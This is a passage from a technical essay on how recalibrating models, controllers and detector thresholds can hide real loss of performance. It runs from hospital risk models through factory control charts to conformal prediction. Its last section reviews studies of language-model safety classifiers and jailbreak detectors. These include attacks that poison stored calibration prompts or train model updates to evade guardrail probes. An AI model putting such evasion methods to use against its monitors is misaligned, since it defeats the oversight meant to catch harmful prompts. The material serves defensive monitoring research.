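| Standard deviation of the outputs | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Patients above a 50% alert threshold | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Events among those patients | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| Slope of the layer | 1 | 1 | 0.27 |

Before the drift, a random patient with the event is in the high-risk group with probability 0.6, and a random patient without it is in the low-risk group with probability 0.9. The model therefore ranks the pair correctly with probability 0.54. In another 42% of pairs, both patients are in the same group. These ties count half, so the AUC is 0.54 + 0.21 = 0.75. After the drift, the same calculation gives 0.2475 + 0.315 = 0.5625.

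Without a refit, the drifted model has a Brier score of 0.18, which is worse than the 0.16 that the hospital would get by giving everyone a risk of 20%. The refit helps, because a doctor who reads "30%" is better informed than one who reads "60%". But it recovers only 0.0225 of the 0.06 by which the Brier score had risen. The other 0.0375 is lost resolution, and the refitted model scores only 0.0025 better than the constant prediction.

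With a 50% threshold, the ward's alerts used to catch 120 of the 200 events. They now catch none, because the highest corrected output is 30%. The lack of alerts is correct under the hospital's rule, since the model can no longer identify any group whose risk is above 50%. However, a calibration chart still shows zero error, as it did when the alerts worked.

### Which readings change

Among the measures that need outcomes, the AUC and the Brier score show that the model has weakened, and refitting cannot restore either to its old value. In *CalArena*, a benchmark of calibration layers with nearly 2,000 experiments, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) prefer to judge a layer by the improvement in a proper score rather than by calibration error, partly because a proper score also reflects damage to the model's predictive performance. The Brier score is a proper score, so the same reasoning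 favours it for monitoring.

The spread of the corrected outputs can be measured as soon as the predictions are made. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) expresses resolution as the variance of the event rate given the prediction. When the outputs are calibrated, that event rate equals the prediction, so the variance of the outputs equals the resolution. In the example, this variance falls from 0.04 to 0.0025. The spread can also narrow because the hospital is seeing patients who are more alike, so a narrower spread doesn't prove that the model has weakened.

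Alert counts are less dependable than the example suggests, because how they change depends on the threshold. At a 50% threshold, the number of alerts falls from 200 to zero. At 25%, it would stay at 200, but the number of events caught would drop from 120 to 60. At 15%, alerts would rise from 200 to 1,000, since even the low-risk group now has a risk of 17.5%. A hospital that counts alerts should also count how many were right.

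The layer's own slope is perhaps the plainest warning, and charting it takes little beyond the refits themselves. The groups' log-odds were 2.60 apart before the drift and 0.70 apart afterwards, so the refit has to multiply the differences by 0.70/2.60, or about 0.27. Slopes this low do occur in practice. Masconi, Matsha and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of model updating strategies*, took five models for undiagnosed diabetes from other countries and recalibrated them for a community in Cape Town, with slopes between 0.26 and 0.54. The layer for the model that needed the strongest correction turns a raw score of 50% into about 17% but leaves a raw 10% at about 10%. Calibration improved for all five models, but discrimination remained poor. The low slopes came from a move to a new population, not drift over time, but the layer made the same kind of correction.

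Three common measures do not reveal the loss after a refit: the mean prediction, the observed-to-expected ratio (the number of events divided by the sum of the predicted probabilities) and the calibration error. The mean prediction and the ratio would have missed this drift even without a refit, because the overall event rate never moved. The calibration error fell because the refit adjusted the slope. An intercept-only refit would have changed nothing, since the event rate was constant, and the calibration error would have stayed at a conspicuous 0.12.

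Scoring the next batch before refitting helps most when the drift is sudden. The first batch after the change would have a slope of 0.27 and a calibration error of 0.12. After the refit, both measures return to normal and stay there, while the AUC remains at 0.5625. If the same loss came in twelve equal steps with a refit after each, every batch would have a slope of about 0.90. With 1,000 patients in a batch, the standard error of the slope is about 0.07 at the start and more than 0.2 by the end, so no single slope would stand out from sampling error.

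### Nine years of loans

In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) compare policies for updating a model, using 1.35 million loans issued between 2007 and 2018. They trained a model on the loans from before 2010 and followed it for nine years under each policy. One policy changed nothing, another refitted an isotonic layer on the previous year's loans, and another retrained the model each year on the previous three years of loans. They always scored the layer on the year after the one they fitted it on.

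| Average, 2010–2018 | AUC | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.147 |
| Layer refitted every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.145 |
| Model retrained every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.140 |

Refitting looks almost as good as retraining if calibration error is the only measure. The refits achieved 87% of retraining's improvement in calibration error, but only 28% of its improvement in the Brier score and none of its improvement in AUC. Calibration error therefore did not reveal the weaker model, even though it was measured on the following year's data, which is good practice. Some of the difference in AUC may not be due to drift, because the frozen model was trained only on loans from 2007 to 2009, but Rahman and Tabassum report that its discrimination declined gradually after 2012.

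The comparison also shows that the loan data still contained useful information that the old model missed. In the earlier example of the noisy ultrasound machine, by contrast, the measurements no longer contain the information, so retraining would recover little. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado separate these cases with a term for information that the inputs contain but the score has lost. Suppose half of all cases have a 90% risk and half have a 10% risk, and a model gives every case 50%. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.16 higher than it could be with the same inputs. A new model could remove that loss, but no calibration layer could.

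### When only the event rate changes

A refit can completely correct the 1,000-patient model for some changes. Suppose a label shift doubles the event rate from 20% to 40%. As before, 60% of patients with the event and 10% of those without it get the high score. The high-risk group now has 300 patients, of whom 240 (80%) have the event, and the low-risk group has 700, of whom 160 (about 23%) do.

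The old outputs of 60% and 10% are therefore too low. As in the earlier referral example, adding a constant corrects them. The refitted layer adds 0.98 to every log-odds value, keeps a slope of 1 and returns the right risk for both groups. The AUC is still 0.75, and a 50% threshold still catches 60% of the events, so the clean calibration chart after the refit is accurate here.

AUC and the Brier score, which worked before, can both mislead when the event rate changes. The AUC is 0.75 even before the refit, when every probability is too low, because it disregards calibration entirely, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out. The Brier score rises from 0.12 to 0.171 even with the refit, although the model is as good as ever, because the uncertainty term has grown from 0.16 to 0.24. Comparing the score with that term corrects for this. The Brier score was 25% below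 the uncertainty term originally and is 29% below it after the change in event rate. In the example where the model weakened, it ended up less than 2% below.

Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, found a similar pattern in loans from the American lender LendingClub. They trained three types of model on loans from 2013 and tested them on loans from 2016, when the default rate had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%. No model's AUC fell. Calibration errors were between 0.071 and 0.081, and adding a single constant to each model's log-odds cut them by 64% to 93%. Brier scores rose by 0.047 to 0.049, and the uncertainty term alone accounted for 0.047 of that increase.

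Shoeibi and colleagues also trained new models on the 2016 loans, to see whether the old ones had missed a change in what predicts default. The new models' AUCs were only 0.008 to 0.016 higher, so retraining helped little. However, the test was not very sensitive. When the researchers artificially changed some of the 2016 outcomes, the test responded clearly only at the strongest setting, which changed 9.2% of them, and only for one type of model.

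They also could not establish why the default rate had risen. The dataset leaves out loans that were still running at the end of its time window, so the 2016 loans may be unrepresentative. If that explains part of the rise, a lender who refitted the layer on these data would overestimate the risk of new loans and overcharge borrowers.

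## Control charts on processes that are being corrected

Factories had this problem decades before hospitals did. Many chemical plants use automatic controllers, which measure the product and adjust the process to bring the next measurement closer to its target. If the plant also keeps a control chart of the product, the chart shows only the error left after correction, as does a monitor behind a regularly refitted calibration layer.

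Staff use a control chart to find the cause of a change and remove it, whereas a controller cancels the effect and leaves the cause in place. According to *Algorithmic Statistical Process Control* (Vander Wiel, Tucker and colleagues, 1992), J. F. MacGregor was apparently the first to suggest, in 1988, that quality engineers chart a process while a controller adjusts it. MacGregor said that controllers could be seen as "bandaids that hide things that should be improved at the process level".

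### A plant that corrected its own product

Vander Wiel and colleagues worked with a General Electric plant that made a polymer resin in batches. Adding more catalyst raised the resin's viscosity, which had a target of 100 on the plant's scale. Before each batch, their controller calculated the dose of catalyst from the previous batch's dose and viscosity.

They also estimated how much the viscosity would have varied if the dose had stayed constant, assuming that each extra gallon added 1.5 units:

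| Typical deviation from the target (root mean square) | 1988, operators adjusted the dose | 1989, controller adjusted the dose |
|---|---|---|
| Actual product | 4.15 | 3.48 |
| Estimate for a constant dose | 6.00 | 8.62 |

The product became more consistent even though the underlying process had become more variable. Someone who charted only the product would have seen an improvement.

The plant later added a CUSUM chart, which led engineers to two faults. A leaky feed valve was leaving catalyst in a pipe, which caused spikes in viscosity when certain reactors started or stopped. Most alarms also coincided with changes in temperature, and an engineering study confirmed that the plant sometimes could not move heat fast enough for the reaction. The company reprogrammed the temperature control and began to modify the heat exchangers. The controller and the chart together reduced the standard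 deviation of viscosity by 35%, but the controller alone would have left both faults in place.

### Where the shift goes

Tsung (2001), in *A Note on Statistical Monitoring of Engineering Controlled Processes*, uses a simple model of such a process. Let d_t be the disturbance, meaning how far reading t would be from its target without any correction, and let x_(t−1) be the adjustment in force at the time. The error in the output is then

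e_t = x_(t−1) + d_t.

An integral controller changes the adjustment after each reading by a fixed fraction k of the error, in the opposite direction:

x_t = x_(t−1) − k·e_t.

If the adjustment starts at zero, it equals −k times the sum of the errors so far, where the fraction k is the controller's gain.

Suppose the average disturbance rises by δ and stays there. The first reading has an expected error of δ, because the controller has not yet reacted. The controller then removes a fraction k of the error, which leaves (1 − k)δ, and it removes the same fraction of the remainder after every later reading. For gains between 0 and 1, this gives

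E(e_t) = δ(1 − k)^(t−1)

E(x_(t−1)) = −δ[1 − (1 − k)^(t−1)].

The expected error falls to zero and the adjustment settles at −δ. Tsung reaches the same result more briefly by noting that an integral controller can settle only when its average adjustment stops changing, which requires an average error of zero.

Subtracting the two formulas gives

E(e_t) − E(x_(t−1)) = δ.

This identity holds at every reading, and it follows directly from the equation for the output, so it holds for other controllers too. The shift moves from the output into the adjustment, and the difference between them always contains all of it. For example, with a gain of 0.3 and a shift of 10 units:

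| Reading after the shift | Expected error | Expected adjustment in force | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10 |
| 2 | 7.0 | −3.0 | 10 |
| 3 | 4.9 | −5.1 | 10 |
| 5 | 2.4 | −7.6 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.4 | −9.6 | 10 |

### The window of opportunity

A chart of the output has only a short time to detect the shift before the controller removes it. Tsung calls this period the "window of opportunity".

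Suppose the shift is two standard deviations, the gain is again 0.3 and the random errors are independent. A Shewhart chart with limits at three standard deviations has a 16% chance of signalling at the first reading, 5% at the second and 2% at the third. Its chance of signalling within six readings is about 24%, compared with 65% if the error had stayed at two standard deviations. After the sixth reading, the chance at each reading is little higher than the ordinary false-alarm rate.

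A better controller shortens the window. With a gain of 0.3, the expected error takes seven corrections to fall below a tenth of the original shift. With a gain of 0.8 it takes two, and with a gain of 1 a single correction removes the whole shift.

Vander Wiel and colleagues left integral control out of the polymer plant's controller, partly because it would have added variation when no shift had occurred, and partly because they wanted to detect shifts and remove their causes. Their controller cancelled about three-quarters of a lasting shift and left the rest visible in the output. The chart was therefore much less sensitive to shifts in the underlying process than it looked. They designed one CUSUM to detect a change of 2.8 units in the average output, but the underlying process had to shift by 10.9 units to produce that change.

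### Charting the output or the adjustment

Since the shift moves into the adjustment, one solution is to chart the adjustment. Under integral control, this resembles a CUSUM chart because the adjustment is proportional to the sum of past errors. Tsung found in simulations that this works well for some processes and badly for others.

The simulated disturbances followed the rule

d_t = φ·d_(t−1) + a_t − θ·a_(t−1),

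where a_t is new random noise at each reading. The parameters φ and θ determine how each disturbance depends on the past. The controller predicted the next disturbance from this rule and cancelled the prediction. This is the best control for such a process in the absence of a shift, but it is not pure integral control, and it can leave part of a lasting shift in the output.

Tsung simulated each of four processes 10,000 times, with a shift of two standard deviations of the disturbance. One Shewhart chart tracked the output and another the adjustment, and each had an average run length of about 370 when nothing was wrong. The table shows Tsung's average run lengths alongside the sizes of the shifts, which follow from the same formulas and are in standard deviations of the charted quantity.

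| φ and θ | Output shift, first reading | Output shift, eventually | Adjustment shift, eventually | Average run length, adjustment chart | Average run length, output chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 7.6 | 40.9 |
| 0.8 and −0.5 | 4.8 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 10.3 | 4.6 |
| −0.8 and 0.5 | 4.8 | 17.2 | 5.7 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| −0.8 and −0.5 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 56.2 | 2.9 |

Which chart detects a shift faster depends on how the process and its controller divide the shift between output and adjustment. When φ is 0.8 and θ is 0.5, the controller removes most of the shift from the output, and the adjustment chart detects it more than five times as fast as the output chart. When φ and θ are both negative, the controller makes only a small adjustment, so most of the shift stays in the output and the adjustment chart takes 56 readings on average to detect it.

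When φ is −0.8 and θ is 0.5, high disturbances tend to alternate with low ones, so the controller responds to a high reading by pushing the next one up. With a lasting shift, this correction increases the output error to more than three times its original size, and both charts detect it almost immediately.

The average of 4.6 readings in the second row is misleading. The first reading after the shift is so far from the target that the output chart signals immediately in about 96% of runs. In the other 4%, correction then makes the shift harder to detect, and the chart needs roughly another 90 readings on average. Tsung plots one such run, in which the output chart missed the shift for at least 50 readings and the adjustment chart caught it at the sixteenth. An engineer who cares about the worst delays might prefer the adjustment chart, despite its longer average delay.

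### Charting both together

An engineer who doesn't know where a shift will appear can chart both quantities. Two charts produce more false alarms than one, so each needs wider limits. Halving each chart's false-alarm rate widens its limits from 3 to about 3.2 standard deviations.

A Hotelling T-squared chart combines the two readings into one number. Let u be the output error and v the adjustment, each measured from its normal average in standard deviations, and let ρ be their normal correlation. Then

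T² = (u² − 2ρuv + v²)/(1 − ρ²).

T² measures how unusual a pair of readings is, given how the two quantities normally move together. Suppose high output errors usually come with low adjustments, with a correlation of −0.8. If the error is two standard deviations high and the adjustment two low, T² is 4.4, which is unremarkable. If both are two standard deviations high, neither crosses the limits of its own chart, but T² is 40, far above the limit of 11.8 that gives the usual false-alarm rate.

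According to Tsung, the T-squared chart tends to do better when the correlation is strong, and two separate charts may do better when it is weak. The T-squared chart can also lose its advantage if the correlation is poorly estimated.

### A calibration layer as an integral controller

A calibration layer with a regularly updated intercept behaves much like an integral controller. Suppose that each month a hospital measures the error in log-odds between its corrected outputs and the observed event rate, and adds a fraction k of this error to the layer's intercept. In the earlier referral example, the event rate doubled and the intercept had to rise by 0.81. With k = 0.5, the expected error in successive months is 0.81, 0.41, 0.20 and 0.10, as the total rise in the intercept approaches 0.81. A full refit each month corresponds to k = 1, so the whole error appears in one month's data and then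 disappears.

By the identity, the remaining error plus the change in the intercept always equals the error the original layer would have had. Refitting does not affect that error, and a hospital that has stored its raw scores can calculate it directly.

Adding a fraction k of the remaining error to the intercept gives the same number as taking an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) of the monthly corrections the original layer would have needed. A chart of the intercept is therefore an EWMA chart of the raw scores' miscalibration. Tsung notes the same correspondence between integral control and EWMA forecasts in factories.

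Some systems update the intercept after every case. If z_t is the raw score in log-odds, y_t is the outcome and σ turns log-odds into a probability, the update is

q_t = σ(z_t + b_t)

b_(t+1) = b_t + η(y_t − q_t).

Here η is a small constant called the step size. Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani (2025), in *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning*, study a broad family of updates like this one. Adding up the changes over T cases gives

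average error = (b_(T+1) − b_1)/(ηT).

If the intercept stays within a fixed range, the average error must shrink towards zero as T grows. For example, suppose the intercept rises by 0.96 over 48,000 patients, with a step size of 0.05. This raises a 10% risk to about 22%, but the average error is 0.04 percentage points.

This result holds however good or bad the model is. That makes it attractive for correction, but it also means that a long-run average error near zero is almost no evidence that the model is good. A related weakness, which Angelopoulos and colleagues point out, is that predictions can swing above and below the right value so that their average error approaches zero while their losses stay high.

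Breaking the errors down by group doesn't necessarily help. The same paper corrects predictions of how long patients at a Boston hospital will stay, using a separate adjustment for each ethnic group or marital status. In the long run, this removes the average error within each group, which benefits the patients. But a monitor that tracks the average error by group would miss drift for the same reason as one that tracks the overall average.

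### Drift too slow for a window

A sudden shift at least appears in the output for a while. A slow drift may never do so. Suppose the intercept that the layer needs rises by r every month. Each month the hospital removes a fraction k of the error and the drift adds r, so

next month's error = (1 − k) × this month's error + r.

Once the error reaches r/k, the amount removed equals the amount added, so the error stays constant however far the drift goes.

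For example, with r = 0.02 and k = 0.5, the error settles at 0.04. If the hospital sees 1,000 patients a month and about 10% have the event, the standard error of one month's intercept is about 0.1. A Shewhart chart would have limits at about 0.3, so an error of 0.04 would almost never cross them except by chance. After four years, the needed intercept would have risen by 0.96, the same change that raised a 10% risk to 22%.

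Even a CUSUM chart can miss an error this small. To avoid false alarms, these charts usually subtract an allowance from each reading and add the result to a running total. If the allowance is 0.05, an average error of 0.04 does not accumulate.

A chart of the layer's intercept would do much better. The intercept varies less at random than a single month's error does, so limits set at three standard deviations would be about 0.17. The average intercept would pass that level after about eleven months. But this assumes that the intercept has a stable normal range. If the event rate has always drifted, the hospital has to decide on medical grounds how large a correction it will accept before it investigates.

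### Prediction sets that keep their coverage

The same kind of controller is also used with conformal prediction, a common way to construct prediction sets. A prediction set is a range or list of answers meant to contain the truth with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. Conformal prediction measures how far past outcomes were from the model's predictions and makes the set wide enough to have contained the chosen share of them. Drift can reduce coverage, the share of sets that actually contain the truth.

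Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, correct for this with feedback. Their method has a target miss rate α and a working miss rate α_t, which determines the width of the next set. After each outcome, the update is

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the set missed the outcome and 0 if it contained it. With a target of 10% and a step size γ of 0.005, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045 and so makes the next set wider. A hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits balance one miss. The working rate depends on the sum of all past coverage errors, just as a factory's adjustment depends on the sum of its output errors.

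Gibbs and Candès prove that the average miss rate approaches the target for any sequence of data. With the values above, it must be within 1.8 percentage points of 10% after 10,000 outcomes. They also tested the method on forecasts of share price volatility. During the 2008 financial crisis, sets with a fixed working rate repeatedly missed the values for the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while the adaptive sets stayed close to 90% coverage.

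A coverage chart would therefore show little about the quality of the model. Suppose a model predicts how many days patients will stay in hospital, and its errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of two days. An interval with 90% coverage extends 3.3 days either side of the prediction. If the model gets worse and the standard deviation doubles, an interval that widens to 6.6 days either side still has 90% coverage. The loss of accuracy appears in the interval's width, which Gibbs and Candès note depends directly on how good the underlying model is.

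*Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani, 2023) explicitly links the adaptive method to factory controllers by showing that it is an integral controller. The paper also reports an extreme case in which a larger step size gave very steady coverage in forecasts of Amazon's share price, partly because the method often returned infinite sets. An infinite set contains every possible price, so it can't miss, but it is useless as a forecast.

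Their own controller can also predict errors and correct for them in advance. They tested it on the official American forecasts of COVID-19 deaths, whose intervals had a target coverage of 80%. During the winter wave of 2020–21, the original intervals for California missed the actual number of deaths in 8 of 10 weeks, and the corrected ones missed it in 3. Intervals with 80% coverage should miss twice in ten weeks on average, so three misses would not be surprising, but eight would be very strong evidence of a problem. The correction improved the intervals, but someone who saw only the corrected ones would have had little reason to look for a fault in the forecasts.

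Slow drift creates the same difficulty here. Gibbs and Candès derive a bound on the coverage error that includes the drift per step divided by the step size, much like r/k. A larger step follows the drift more closely but makes the width more erratic, so the best step size depends on how fast the data change, which users rarely know. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) presents a method that adapts when the speed of the drift changes. The method improves coverage, but it should also make coverage less useful as a warning.

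The natural remedy is to chart the interval width, but the control limits have to suit the controller. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) explains that a controller's settings affect both how it responds to coverage errors and how wide its intervals are. Wider intervals may also just mean that the outcomes have become harder to predict.

### Where the comparison with factories breaks down

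A factory's correction changes the product, whereas a calibration layer changes only the reported probability. When the polymer plant added the right amount of catalyst, the viscosity returned to 100 and customers received good resin, even if a valve was still leaking. After recalibration, a model may still rank patients worse than it did before it drifted.

This loss doesn't appear in the identity, which covers only the quantity the controller corrects. In the earlier example of the noisier ultrasound machine, an intercept-only layer may have no average error to correct, so both the output error and the intercept can stay near zero.

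Another difference is that a model's outcomes may arrive late, while a factory can often measure its product within minutes or hours. Gibbs and Candès left this problem open. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024) addresses forecasts made several steps ahead. It updates each threshold according to whether the prediction set issued that many steps earlier contained the outcome.

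Delay can make a simple correction unstable. Suppose outcomes arrive one month too late for the next update, and the hospital adds the full measured error to its current intercept each month. That error comes from predictions made before the latest correction, so the hospital corrects the same shift twice. After a shift of 0.81, the errors in successive months would be 0.81, 0.81, 0, −0.81, −0.81 and 0, and this cycle would repeat indefinitely.

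The polymer plant had a similar problem because laboratory results sometimes arrived after the next batch had started. Vander Wiel and colleagues solved it by estimating what the viscosity would have been without adjustment and calculating the dose from that estimate. A hospital can do the equivalent by fitting each new correction to the stored raw scores instead of adding to the previous correction.

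Delay has one advantage for the monitor, which is a much longer window of opportunity than in a factory. If outcomes take a year, the hospital makes a year of predictions before it can correct a sudden shift, and all of them contain the full error. However, the window opens only after patients have received the wrong probabilities.

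## Recalibrating the alarm threshold of a detector

Sometimes the drifting model is itself the safety device. An anomaly detector at a waterworks scores each reading and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A classifier that screens requests to a chatbot works the same way. The scores need not be probabilities, but staff can investigate only a limited number of false alarms, so operators refit the threshold to hold the false-alarm rate, the share of normal cases that set off an alarm, at a target such as 1%. This is another case of feedback control, with the threshold as the adjustment and the false-alarm rate as the output.

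### How operators set the threshold

For a 1% target, the procedure has three steps:

1. Collect recent cases that are normal, or that the operators assume to be normal.
2. Score them with the current model.
3. Place the threshold at the 99th percentile of these scores. With 1,000 cases, that is about the tenth-highest score.

The procedure does not need examples of true events, which are often rare and slow to confirm. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes a version from the network company Cisco that recalibrates a security detector's scores each time the company retrains the detector. On one held-out sample, the false-alarm rate stayed within 2.3% of its target (so a 1% target gave between 0.977% and 1.023%) for all targets from 10% down to 0.1%.

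According to *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026), the method also guarantees that if the operators use m independent normal cases, the true false-alarm rate exceeds its target by at most √(ln(2/δ)/2m) with probability 1 − δ. For 1,000 cases and δ = 5%, that margin is 4.3 percentage points, though the typical error at a 1% target is about 0.3 points. Controlling false positives does not by itself limit how many unsafe cases the detector misses, according to the same paper.

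### Fewer detections at the same false-alarm rate

Suppose the scores of normal cases follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of true events have mean 3 and the same spread. The threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate is 2.33. If d is the separation between the two means, in standard deviations, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, then

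share of events caught = Φ(d − 2.33).

When the separation d is 3, the detector catches about 75% of events. If drift halves d to 1.5 and the operators refit the threshold, the detector catches about 20%. The false-alarm rate is 1% in both cases.

The total number of alarms hardly changes either. If one case in 1,000 is a true event, the share of all cases that set off an alarm is

before: 0.999 × 1% + 0.001 × 75% = 1.07%

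after: 0.999 × 1% + 0.001 × 20% = 1.02%.

The exact difference is 0.055 percentage points. Over n cases, the standard error of the alarm rate is about 10/√n percentage points. The difference equals three standard errors when n is about (3 × 10/0.055)², or roughly 300,000 cases.

Even that is optimistic, because it assumes the false-alarm rate is exactly 1% after the refit. A threshold fitted on 5,000 normal cases gives a rate with a standard error of 0.14 points, more than twice the change the operators are looking for.

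The share of alarms that are real is much more informative. It falls from 7% to 2%, so among 200 investigated alarms the staff would find about 4 true events instead of 14. Those 200 alarms would come from about 19,000 cases.

### When the refit repairs the detector and when it disables it

Whether the refit itself causes the loss depends on which scores have moved. The table continues the example.

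| Change in the scores | False alarms, old threshold | Events caught, old threshold | False alarms, refitted | Events caught, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 75% | 1% | 75% |
| All scores rise by 1.5 | 20% | 99% | 1% | 75% |
| Only normal scores rise by 1.5 | 20% | 75% | 1% | 20% |
| Only event scores fall by 1.5 | 1% | 20% | 1% | 20% |

If all scores rise together, the refit restores the detector completely. If only the normal scores rise, the old threshold still catches 75% of events but raises many false alarms, and refitting it cuts detection to 20%. Operators who see the false-alarm rate jump to 20% can't tell from that number which of these has happened.

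If only the event scores fall, the false-alarm rate stays the same, so monitoring that rate does not reveal the drop in detection, with or without a refit. This may be common in security work, since Berlin writes that malicious data drift rapidly while benign data stay comparatively stable.

In *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, Varshney (2026) tested threshold refitting on artificial scores. Refitting recovered 91% of the accuracy lost when all scores shifted together by a large amount, but only 17% to 37% of the accuracy lost when the signal weakened relative to the noise.

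Refitting the threshold can work well on real data. *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (2026) describes a detector that recognises ships by their radio signals and raises an alarm for unknown ones. Its threshold was set for a 5% false alarm rate, but at least ten days later the rate was 20.9%. A new threshold, fitted on about five hours of recent signals from known ships, lowered the rate to 5.3%, and the detector still caught 88.8% of the unknown ships.

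### A water plant over four years

The anomaly detector in *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* was less successful. The researchers used data from SWaT, a small working water purification plant built for security research. Their model learns how 51 sensors and actuators normally behave together, and its anomaly score is its error in reconstructing their readings. The alarm depends on how much this score has risen since the previous ten-second window. The researchers set the threshold for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, or about one false alarm every three hours.

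| Recording | Content | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 7 days of normal operation, then 4 days with 41 attacks | Training and first test |
| 2017 | 6 days of normal operation | Recalibration |
| July 2019 | 4 hours with 6 attacks | Later test |
| December 2019 | 4 hours with 5 attacks | Later test |

In 2015 the model raised alarms for 20 of the 41 attacks. On the normal data from 2017, the old threshold gave a false-alarm rate of around 1%, or three to four alarms an hour, many of them from the same few sensors. The researchers then refitted the threshold on the 2017 data. The false-alarm rate stayed on target in 2019, but they report that the model could no longer detect attacks effectively.

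A second version of the model, which reads the plant's network traffic, also kept its false-alarm rate after recalibration but caught only 2 of 6 attacks in 2019. Its prediction errors had grown as well.

The researchers interpret recalibration's failure as indirect evidence of concept drift. They reason that recalibration can correct a change in the inputs, such as ageing sensors, so its failure suggests that the plant's configuration had changed. They recommend retraining.

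I think the failure shows that attacks had become harder to separate from normal operation, but not why. Ageing sensors can also reduce the separation if they add noise, and no new threshold would correct that. Retraining on the 2017 data did not solve the problem either. The retrained model kept its false-alarm rate in 2019 but failed to detect attacks effectively. The plant may have changed again after 2017, or the 2019 attacks may have been harder to detect.

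The 2019 recordings also cover only four hours. At the target rate, that should include one or two false alarms, so the recordings are a weak test of whether the rate held. The network version caught 22 of 41 attacks in 2015. A detector that was still that good would catch two or fewer out of six about a quarter of the time.

### Safety classifiers for language models

Two studies from November 2026 report both false alarms and detection for classifiers that screen prompts to language models. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) examines probes, which are simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations and flag harmful prompts. Shire and Kim kept each probe and its threshold fixed while they replaced the language model with a newer version. In 18 comparisons with a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the actual rate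 at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one. The AUC never changed by more than 0.006.

In the worst case, an update of Mistral-7B, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.0% to 15.1%. The probe also caught more of the harmful prompts, up from 39.6% to 79.1%, because the scores of both harmful and harmless prompts had risen. Shire and Kim then refitted the threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts. False alarms returned to 1%, and the probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts, slightly fewer than before the update. On another set of prompts, detection fell from 71.3% before the update to 62.6% after the refit. In the other seven comparisons where they refitted the threshold, detection ended close to its original level or above it.

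Most of these refits were therefore real repairs. But the false-alarm rate was back on target in all nine comparisons, including the two with a loss, so operators could not have used it to distinguish the real repairs from the losses.

In the one case where false alarms fell by more than half, between two versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct, the probe's detection rate also fell, from 73.8% to 36.5%. Such a drop in false alarms therefore deserves more attention than it would normally get. Refitting the threshold would lower it and recover some of the lost detections.

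Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model do something it would normally refuse. They first set thresholds for 5% false alarms on a curated set of instructions, then refitted them on prompts from real users. For a detector called MTK on the model Llama-2, the results were:

| Threshold fitted on | False alarms among real users | Average detection over 12 kinds of attack |
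|---|---|---|
| Curated instructions | 23.6% | 96.5% |
| Real users' prompts | 5.4% | 57.0% |

The detector did not change between the rows, so the refit only showed how much it could catch within its false-alarm limit. Detection also varied widely around the average, depending on the kind of attack. MTK caught 11.4% of one kind of attack that adds a suffix to a harmful request, despite an AUC of 0.94, because the attack's scores were bunched just below the threshold. With a slightly lower threshold, MTK caught all of them at a false-alarm rate of 7.6%. A threshold fitted on 200 prompts has a standard error of about 1.5 points in its false-alarm rate, so whether a refit catches this attack could depend on chance.

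Recalibration sometimes makes a detector miss more true cases and still fails to keep the false-alarm rate at its calibrated level. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes a text-similarity check on AI agents, with the threshold set high enough that none of 192 harmless calibration replies triggered an alarm. For one of the two models tested, the check then caught 1 of 19 true cases instead of 11, and it still flagged 7.8% of harmless replies to new kinds of task.

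### True events among the normal cases

The percentile is also reliable only if the recent cases are normal. Shire and Kim tested a refit that keeps the flagged share of unlabelled traffic constant, which makes a detector less sensitive during a wave of attacks. When harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% of the traffic, the refit raised the threshold, and the probes caught only 21% to 23% of the harmful prompts in their main set. At 25% harmful traffic, the probes caught 5% or less.

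Stored normal cases avoid this problem if nobody can tamper with them. Shire and Kim replaced ten of 1,000 stored prompts with harmful ones that had very high scores. These became the ten highest scores in the set, so the threshold rose above the score of every harmless prompt, and the probes caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

### Testing with known positives

Operators can check for lost detection directly by testing the detector on events they already know to be real. They can rescore archived events after every refit, or plant test events in the live data. In the earlier example, the detector should flag about 15 of 20 known events if it catches 75% of events, but only about 4 if it catches 20%. Operators could therefore see the loss with 20 known events, whereas seeing it in the alarm rate would take about 300,000 ordinary cases.

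Shire and Kim tried this against sabotage. They trained updates that lowered a probe's scores for one category of harmful prompt and left the others alone. Some of these updates escaped both a check of the AUC and an estimate of the false-alarm rate. Shire and Kim then rescored between 47 and 99 harmful prompts from each category, which they had kept out of both the attack and its evaluation. At the stronger attack setting, eight updates had cut detection of their category by at least ten points even after a refit, and this test exposed all of them. But Shire and Kim added the test after seeing the attacks' results, and no attacker tried to evade it. It also protects only the categories it includes, and only while attackers don't know which prompts it uses.

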